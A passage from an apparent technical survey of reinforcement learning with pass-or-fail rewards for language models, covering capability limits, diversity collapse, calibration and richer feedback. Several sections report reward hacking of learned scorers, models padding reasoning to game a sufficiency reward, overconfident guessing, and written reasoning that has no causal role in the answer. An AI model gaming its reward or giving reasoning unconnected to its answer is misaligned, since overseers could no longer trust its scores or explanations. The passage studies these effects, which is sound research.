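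A high threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes genuine solutions that the base model seldom finds. Everyone in the dispute agrees that training makes models more reliable, so Cover@0.8 can't settle whether training does anything else. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses more directly, by reading the successful attempts on GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

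Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO outperformed its base at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024. They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. If 30% of attempts use sound reasoning and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use unsound reasoning and get it 20% of the time, the pass rate is 41%. The average advantage is then +1.0 for a sound attempt and −0.43 for an unsound one, so training favors sound reasoning.

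Manual checks and the automatic judge gave conflicting results. People are more trustworthy judges, but Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more attempts and spot-checked the judge by hand, but a judge that was too strict about the base model's looser writing style could produce the same gap. Luck probably explains part of the base models' advantage on mathematics with short answers, but it doesn't explain their advantage on programming.

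### Combining known skills

Researchers can better judge whether a skill is new if they know exactly what the model could do before. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model made-up functions on strings, each separately. One function might reverse a word and another might repeat it. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to apply one function to the output of another, which the researchers regard as a new skill built from old ones.

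*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes an even more controlled experiment, in which the researchers also knew everything in the pretraining data. They pretrained a small transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it with only a pass-or-fail reward for the final answer. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely could, even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successes raised performance faster at first, but the gains then leveled off. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 69% of three-part mathematics problems after training that included two-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems.

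A modest improvement in each skill can look like a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. Raising each step to 70% gives $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, about 70 times as much. They tested this with invented algebraic systems that couldn't have been in the pretraining data. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. The product of a model's success rates on the single steps predicted its success on the chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

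Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they count a problem as out of reach when 128 attempts would typically all fail. But a model with a pass rate of 0.0024 would solve the problem 92% of the time if it had 1,024 attempts, and Yue and colleagues would say that the base model could already do it. Whether the change counts as a new ability or better reliability therefore depends on $k$, the number of attempts allowed. The distinction matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 30% of the time, its pass rate is about one in 29 billion, which is too low to detect with any practical number of attempts. At 95% per step, the pass rate is 36%. A model that improves this much has gained an ability in any practical sense, even if each step only became more reliable.

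*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that training raised an image-reading model's success rate on two-turn mazes from under 1% to about 10%, and presents this as an extension of what the model can do. But a model that solves a maze on only 0.5% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Without a test that gives the untrained model that many attempts at each maze, the result could mean either that training added a new ability or that it made the model more reliable at mazes it could already solve.

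Other experiments found that models can learn separate skills without learning to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems on each skill, but in almost all cases failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if its fine-tuning examples had included some two-part problems. Without them, the model didn't improve, even though it could do each part.

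Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. The first is whether the model has to work out how to combine skills. In the invented algebraic systems, the problem lists the operations, so the model only has to carry them out in order. In *OMEGA*, the model has to work out how two ideas fit together, which it doesn't learn by becoming more reliable at each one. The second difference is whether the model ever succeeds at combining skills by chance. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. With direct reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training. After a warm-up with examples of combined functions, accuracy was 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50% and 61%. Most of the improvement came from the warm-up, which made successes common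 enough for the model to learn from reward.

How well a model learns to combine skills also depends on the shape of the combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It found that training carried over to larger sets of numbers and to forms of expression that the model hadn't seen. The model learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on those nested to the right, such as $a-(b\div(c-d))$. A single average score over all forms would not have shown these differences.

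### Ways to get a first success

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can change the reward so that some failures score higher than others, or change the attempts so that some of them succeed. Most of the recent methods change the attempts.

Cai and colleagues use a *curriculum*, which adjusts the difficulty of the training problems to what the model can currently do. They give the model 256 attempts at each problem and sort the problems by how soon it first succeeds. They then train mostly on problems that are hard but that the model sometimes solves, and repeat the process with the improved model. Over three rounds and five starting models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

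This is a large gain, but the curriculum isn't the only change. In each round, the model also trains on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it can solve. The final reward is still a pass-or-fail mark, so the result shows that training with such a reward can build on new ideas once the model has them, but not that it can supply them. The experiment that trained only on problems with eight failures in eight attempts is a better test of selection alone, because it used no teacher.

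Another method, used by Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, adds two solved examples to half of the prompts at the start of training and gradually reduces that share to zero. They tested it on Q, a programming language used for financial databases and rare in training data. The starting model solved 0% of the problems, or 0.4% with examples in the prompt. Tested without examples, it solved 5.0% after ordinary GRPO and 26.3% after GRPO with the temporary examples.

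Both runs on Q used a graded reward, with partial credit for each test a program passed and a bonus for passing them all. Failed programs could therefore get different scores, so GRPO could learn even when no program was fully correct. Without examples, the model mostly learned to write valid code, and 89% of its programs were valid but few solved the problem. The comparison suggests that partial credit helped the model start learning and that better attempts helped it improve further. However, no run used a pass-or-fail reward, so it is unclear how much partial credit added. With a different training algorithm, the examples lowered scores on two of five puzzles, in one case from 8.7% to 1.7%.

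In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) do without a teacher. They first train a copy of the model to break problems into smaller questions, rewarding it when those questions lead to at least one correct solution. A second copy then trains on the original problems. When its average reward on a problem is low, it gets the smaller questions as a hint and learns to reproduce the resulting correct solutions without the hint. General hints improved pass@k more, while specific hints improved pass@1 more, perhaps because a specific hint leaves fewer ways to solve the problem.

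The method leaves the second copy's reward unchanged and adds a fine-tuning step on that copy's successful hinted attempts. Since both copies start from the same model, the knowledge must already have been there in some form, and the hints made it easier to use. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also changes the attempts but not the reward, using a model from an earlier run of reinforcement learning. For the first 60 steps, the earlier model replaces a few tokens in one of every 16 attempts, at points where its predictions differ strongly from the current policy's.

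When a model first solves a problem with hints and later solves it without them, the form of the reward wasn't what had prevented it from solving the problem before.

### Gains from random rewards

Training on rewards unrelated to the correct answer can still improve a model's math scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews results in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that rewarding certain wrong answers also helped this model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

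In the basic policy gradient, a random reward should achieve nothing on average. If the advantage $A$ is independent of the attempt $y$ and averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

One explanation for the gains is *clipping*, a rule in PPO and GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. The upper limit never affects a token with probability 0.9, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, but the lower limit still restricts how far it can fall. Random rewards can therefore push the model toward what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and on this account its scores improved because it did so more often.

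A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that couldn't have been in its training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines activity inside Qwen models and also attributes the gains to the models retrieving stored answers. Part of the improvement may also have come from the prompt format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that the base model's starting score was probably too low because the prompts didn't match the format it was trained on.

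*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and gives the model no useful signal about the task. *Checking the Checkers* adds that some researchers have also found gains in other model families and consider the clipping effect too small to explain them. It leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules. The contamination result is still the most informative for MATH-500 because it predicts where the gains should disappear, and they largely did disappear on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

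*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect as a measurement. If a model improves with random rewards, the rewards can't have taught it which answers were right, so the improvement shows what further training alone can draw out of the model. In one test with prompts made of random tokens, the outcome depended strongly on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control for any claim that a reward taught a model something. In the MATH-500 figures, the gain from random rewards was almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

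Many of the experiments on both sides of the dispute used Qwen2.5 models and older mathematics benchmarks, so they share this weakness. It also affects the claim of a ceiling, because a base model that has memorized some of the answers will score higher at large $k$ than it would by reasoning alone. The tests with invented functions, rewriting rules and algebraic systems are less exposed to this problem, and they are also where reward training most clearly produced abilities that the starting model hardly ever showed.

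## Theory and experiments on what a pass-or-fail reward leaves undetermined

A pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't favor one way of being correct over another. A model can get full reward whether it writes the same proof every time or a different one each time. It can also get full reward for a lucky guess stated with complete confidence, or for a correct answer accompanied by reasoning that has nothing to do with how it found the answer. How these properties change in training depends on the starting model, the algorithm and anything the developer adds to the objective.

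### Many policies with a perfect score

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the example of a base model with five possible answers to a prompt. The answers have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Every policy that gives only correct answers has an average reward of 1, whether it always gives the first answer or mixes all three.

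Of all the policies that are always right, one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The base model is right half the time, so dividing its probabilities for the three right answers by 0.5 gives this policy's probabilities, which are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman calls this policy the *filtered model* because it is the base model with the wrong answers filtered out.

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. All correct answers score the same, so the best policy keeps them in the base model's proportions. At $\beta = 0.5$ the five probabilities are about 0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.06. At $\beta = 0.1$ the wrong answers have almost vanished. In principle, a pass-or-fail reward and a small KL penalty are enough to preserve variety. But if $\beta$ is exactly zero, as in many recent recipes, every policy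 that is always right gets the same score as the filtered model.

### Why variety falls during training

The tie between policies doesn't by itself explain why trained models become less varied, since narrow policies score no higher than broad ones. The path of gradient ascent explains more. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each answer and gives that answer a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $J$ is the current pass rate, then

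$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

At the start of Dymetman's example, $J = 0.5$, so the numbers for the three correct answers rise at rates of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.09. The second answer starts as the most likely of the three, and its lead grows. If the policy follows this gradient exactly until it is right 99% of the time, the three probabilities are about 0.04, 0.78 and 0.17. With unlimited training, the second answer's probability would approach 1. A real network shares parameters between answers, so the results would differ, but answers that start out more likely have the same kind of advantage.

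In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. To a first approximation, it falls when most of the tokens with positive advantages were already likely.

They also found a cause unrelated to the reward. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before comparing the new policy with the old one. On average, this makes the computed ratio of new to old probabilities slightly too large. Clipping then stops increases in a token's probability too early and decreases too late, which makes it harder for unlikely tokens to become more likely. Using full precision for the model's outputs fixes the problem. In their experiments, runs that kept more entropy throughout training tended to reach higher test accuracy.

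### When the network can't represent the filtered model

A KL penalty protects variety less well if the network can't represent the filtered model. Suppose training can reach only two policies in the five-answer example. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the filtered model's proportions among the correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of attempts. For $\beta$ below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher, because its five extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for being further from the base model.

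Dymetman demonstrates a fuller collapse with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. The model's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model gives about half of its probability to the other six correct strings. At $\beta = 0.1$, training put 97% on 000 alone.

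The restriction on the model, which Dymetman considers the main cause of this collapse, explains only part of it. A model of this kind that always passes can write at most three different strings, but it could write 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions, and that policy has a higher penalized score than always writing 000. So the last step, from three strings to one, must come from gradient ascent. In Dymetman's tests, an unrestricted model also collapsed when the penalty was small, but it collapsed much less when training started from the solution for a larger penalty.

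### Training toward the filtered model

A developer can instead make the filtered model the explicit target. The usual KL divergence averages over the answers that the policy gives, so a correct answer that the policy has dropped hardly affects it. The reverse calculation averages over the target's answers, which makes every dropped answer costly. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of measures between the two, controlled by a number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Up to a constant factor and a cap on large values, an answer $y$ earns

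$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the filtered model and $\pi$ is the current policy. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and the narrowed policy of 0.04, 0.78 and 0.17. The neglected first answer earns $\sqrt{0.20/0.04} - 1 = 1.24$, the dominant second answer earns $\sqrt{0.44/0.78} - 1 = -0.25$, and a wrong answer earns −1. Near $\alpha = 1$, all correct answers earn almost the same, and the method becomes ordinary policy gradient training.

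Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose checker accepts or rejects each proof. They trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and held back 200 for testing:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
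| Reward for the best of several attempts | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| Filtered target, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Filtered target, $\alpha = 0.96$ | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| Filtered target, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO's proofs also drew on a narrower range of lemmas, and for one theorem it wrote the same proof all 16 times. The setting $\alpha = 0.96$ kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy with almost no loss of coverage, but part of that result is probably luck, because $\alpha = 0.97$ reached only 81.5% at 256 attempts. One theorem is worth half a percentage point, and the lead of $\alpha = 0.25$ over best-of-several training is two theorems. The general trade-off is more convincing, because accuracy rises and coverage falls fairly steadily across 13 values of $\alpha$.

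The score in this method depends on how often the policy currently gives an answer, so a designer couldn't write it down in advance as a fixed reward. The objective is different, but the only outside information it requires is still a pass-or-fail mark.

Ordinary training doesn't always reduce coverage. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average across five benchmarks from 19% to 43% with one attempt and from 63% to 69% with 32 attempts. That is a single training run, and the starting model could still overtake the trained one with more than 32 attempts. In the Lean experiment, though, the starting model had already overtaken GRPO by 16 attempts.

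### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another remedy is to reward a group of $k$ attempts if at least one succeeds. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first proposing to train for pass@k in this way, and Walder and Karkhanis with extending the method to graded rewards, where the group's reward is its highest score.

The usual explanation for its benefits is that it keeps answers varied. For pass-or-fail rewards with a KL penalty, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that it works differently. The best policy still gives the correct answers to each prompt in the base model's proportions. What changes is how hard training pushes on each prompt. Ordinary one-attempt training has the same best policy if a correct answer earns

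$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

instead of 1, where $p^*$ is the prompt's pass rate under that policy. Solving their equation for $k = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$ gives:

| Base pass rate | Best policy, ordinary reward | Best policy, best-of-four reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |

The best-of-four reward lowers the pass rate on the easier problem and raises it on the harder one. Across the two problems, the average pass rate is 43% instead of 48%, but the share solved within four attempts is 83% instead of 62%. A different scalar reward is enough to produce this effect, because every correct answer to a prompt gets the same multiplier. To calculate the multiplier, the developer must first estimate the base model's pass rate on each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues report that their version matched a method that scores whole groups, using a fraction of the compute.

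Best-of-$k$ scoring favors variety on a single prompt when nobody can tell in advance which approach will work. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example, slightly simplified here, in which a safe approach always scores 0.5 and a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe approach is better for a single attempt. When only the better of two attempts counts, two safe attempts average 0.5, two risky ones 0.44, and one of each 0.625. A policy that makes both attempts independently does best by choosing the risky approach 40% of the time, which averages 0.55.

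Without a KL penalty, no fixed reward for single attempts makes that 40% mixture the only best policy, so the objective has to change. A policy given the results of its earlier attempts can do even better. Poiani and colleagues prove that it needs only the best score so far and the running total of the current attempt. They also prove that in the worst case, learning to maximize the best score of $k$ attempts takes about $k$ times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning.

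Shifting effort toward hard prompts can backfire because all prompts share one network. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that an update can improve pass@k while lowering pass@1. Training for a particular $k$ also doesn't always give the best result at that $k$. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines the signals for many values of $k$, did better at pass@1 than a standard policy gradient that trains for pass@1 directly.

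### Rewards that favor guessing

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. A guess that is right with probability $p$ gets $p$ on average, so guessing gets more reward on average than saying "I don't know", even when $p$ is 0.01.

With a penalty of $c$ points for wrong answers, a guess that has probability $p$ of being right scores $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. The reward is still one number per attempt, but the developer has to choose a single threshold for all users, and a doctor would probably want a different one from a quiz contestant.

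A model that states its confidence leaves that choice to the user. Under a pass-or-fail reward, however, a right answer earns 1 whether the model attaches a confidence of 60% or 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a term for the stated confidence $q$. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward works out to

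$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Stating a confidence of $q = p$ therefore maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$, so more reliable answers earn more. For $p = 0.6$, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty earns 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer that is 60% likely to be right earns at most −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, has the same problem even when the point for correctness is included. The 60% answer then earns $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any measure of this kind works if its values are bounded and correctness has enough weight, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

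They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs, so certainty was often unjustified. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets:

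| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass-or-fail reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pass-or-fail model had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Asking the pass-or-fail model to analyze its own uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not the prompt.

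The separate confidence model did almost as well on the training task. On mathematics, both remedies reduced the calibration error from 0.26 under the pass-or-fail reward to 0.10. The separate model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones there, but it requires training and running a second large model. On unfamiliar datasets, an error of 0.21 is still large, and the model trained with the Brier term sometimes assigned contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

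A different scalar reward can thus restore calibration, although no scalar reward for single answers could make a model answer "heads" half the time. A scorer can check a stated confidence against the result because it appears in the text of each answer, whereas the share of "heads" answers can be measured only over many attempts.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

An outcome reward depends on the final answer, so it influences the written reasoning only if the reasoning affects that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of how often the reasoning does.

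The first, *causal importance*, cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its eventual answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens, the measure is

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A value near zero means that the answer was settled almost before the reasoning began.

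The second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the reasoning can skip steps and still pass, but a low score is good evidence that the text is too vague to check.

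In one experiment, three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model were trained with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, from geometry to rotating matrices. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one logic puzzle, the Llama model's reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its prompt.

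The likely reason is that the models didn't need written reasoning for these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this second model was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that wrote out its reasoning. On the remaining tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

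When a task requires reasoning, rewarding the answer can also improve the reasoning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Both measures also rose reliably on the puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding answers favors sound reasoning if sound reasoning succeeds more often. That advantage disappears when a model can get the answer without its written reasoning.

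Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had almost no causal importance or sufficiency, and had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised causal importance after reinforcement learning from 0.05 to about 0.4, and sufficiency from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also ended higher. The reward was the same pass-or-fail mark throughout, so these gains came from changing the starting model.

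The second remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Whichever one was added, both measures generally improved, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also deleted paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the gains remained. The added rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the starting model almost always failed, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

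The sufficiency reward is an ordinary scalar reward, since a scorer can compute it from the text. Causal importance also depends on the probabilities that the current policy gives to its answers, so the same text can receive different rewards at different points in training. A model could also increase its causal importance reward by settling on an answer later in the text, without improving its reasoning. If sufficiency and correctness are added with equal weight, a wrong answer with clear reasoning receives as much reward as a right answer with reasoning that nobody can follow.

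## Experiments that give language models richer feedback

If the form of a pass-or-fail mark limits what a language model learns, more detailed feedback should help when everything else stays the same. But giving more detailed feedback nearly always changes something else too. A critique from a much larger model adds that model's knowledge, and a second attempt at each problem takes extra computing. The fairest experiments train two copies of the same base model with the same amount of computing, one on pass-or-fail marks and the other on detailed feedback, and derive both signals from the same facts. The error message from a crashed program is good feedback to test this way, because ordinary training already runs the program but uses only the fact that it failed.

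### Scores for single steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) is the best-known early evidence for process rewards. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each choose among up to 1,860 finished solutions per problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. This is evidence that step labels produce a better reward model. The study didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions on either reward model's scores, so it leaves open whether step rewards produce a better problem solver.

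DeepSeek tried step rewards in reinforcement learning while developing DeepSeek-R1 and listed them as an unsuccessful attempt. It found steps in general reasoning hard to define and hard to grade, because automatic labels were poor and human labeling didn't scale. A learned step scorer was also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it required more computing power. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, which agrees with the OpenAI result.

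These difficulties are smaller when a program can check the steps. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using the same 14,000 questions and training budget in every run. The baseline run rewarded only F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. Other runs also rewarded searches that made progress. One measure of progress, *coverage*, is the share of a question's subquestions for which the model has found the supporting passages. Another, *answer match*, checks only whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer.

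The team tried two ways of using the extra reward. The first adds it to the final score, which spreads it over the whole attempt. The second, *local credit*, compares attempts at the same question search by search and changes the advantage only for the words of each query. With coverage, adding the extra reward to the final score raised average F1 over seven benchmarks from 51.3 to 52.6, while local credit raised it to 54.3, a gain more than twice as large.

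The comparison with the baseline is less even, because coverage requires annotated passages that the baseline never used. Answer match is a fairer test, since it requires only the reference answer, which the baseline's reward also uses. With local credit, it raised F1 modestly on three tests whose questions require several facts, by 2.0 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 5.4 on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue. These gains may be slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues consulted the benchmarks during development. The coverage-trained model found more evidence than the baseline, but the two answered about equally well when they had equal evidence, so the training mainly improved the searching.

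### Rubrics and mixed rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge marks separately, such as whether a medical answer warns about a drug interaction. Training usually adds the marks together, so the policy still learns from one number. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the answers in each group by correctness, then uses a learned step score to order answers that are equally correct. In a group of six without ties, the advantages run from +2 for the best answer down to −2 in steps of 0.8. In the paper's illustration, the answer with the highest step score is wrong, so it gets −0.4 rather than the +2 it would get from ranking by step score alone.

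With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 65.2% on medical questions, compared with 62.7% for GRPO with a correctness reward. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, it averaged 59.5%, compared with 57.7% for GRPO. The step scorer was a separate model with medical training, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge. The method also beat weighted sums of the same two rewards, which is better evidence that how they are combined matters.

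When trained on only the step score and a formatting reward, without the correctness check, the model gave unusable answers to the medical questions. Ranking correctness first protects against this only in groups that contain a correct answer. If all six answers are wrong, the one with the highest step score still gets +2. This lets the policy learn from groups that would teach it nothing under GRPO, but it can also reward the policy for exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Pronesti and colleagues report that ranking correctness first reduces the damage from such exploitation in longer training, and that the method also works on open-ended medical questions graded with rubrics.

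Checkable steps are safer where they exist. The same table includes an earlier model from this line of research that averaged 60.8% when trained with GRPO and automatic checks on each step of the bias assessment. A version trained with DAPO averaged 51.6%. The 9.2-point difference between training algorithms is three times the gain from adding step checks to GRPO.

### From a written critique to a weight update

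A policy gradient needs a number, so a written critique can't go into it directly. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use critiques during training to improve answers that the model will later have to write without them. Their first method works as follows:

1. The model answers the original prompt $x_0$ eight times, and each answer gets a reward.
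2. A judge model reads each answer and writes a critique of up to 200 words.
3. The model reads the prompt, its answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer $y_1$.
4. The revision gets a reward $R(y_1)$. Its advantage is this reward minus $\bar R_0$, the average reward of the eight first answers.
5. Training adjusts the probability of the revision given the original prompt, as if the model had never seen the critique:

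$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(y_1) - \bar R_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

The critique changes which answers the model writes, so training can reinforce answers that the model would seldom have found alone. The critique itself doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose one of the eight first answers is right, so that $\bar R_0 = 0.125$. A correct revision then has an advantage of +0.875, even if all eight revisions are correct. If the method subtracted the revisions' average reward instead, every advantage would be zero when all eight were correct.

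An exact correction would weight each revision by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the critique. On AIME problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142, which makes the weights unusable. Song and colleagues therefore leave them out and accept that the update no longer follows the exact gradient of expected reward.

Their second method trains the model to predict the critique itself, token by token, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Even if every attempt fails, the model then has something to learn from each critique. This table shows first-attempt accuracy without critiques, after training Llama-3.1-8B:

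| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
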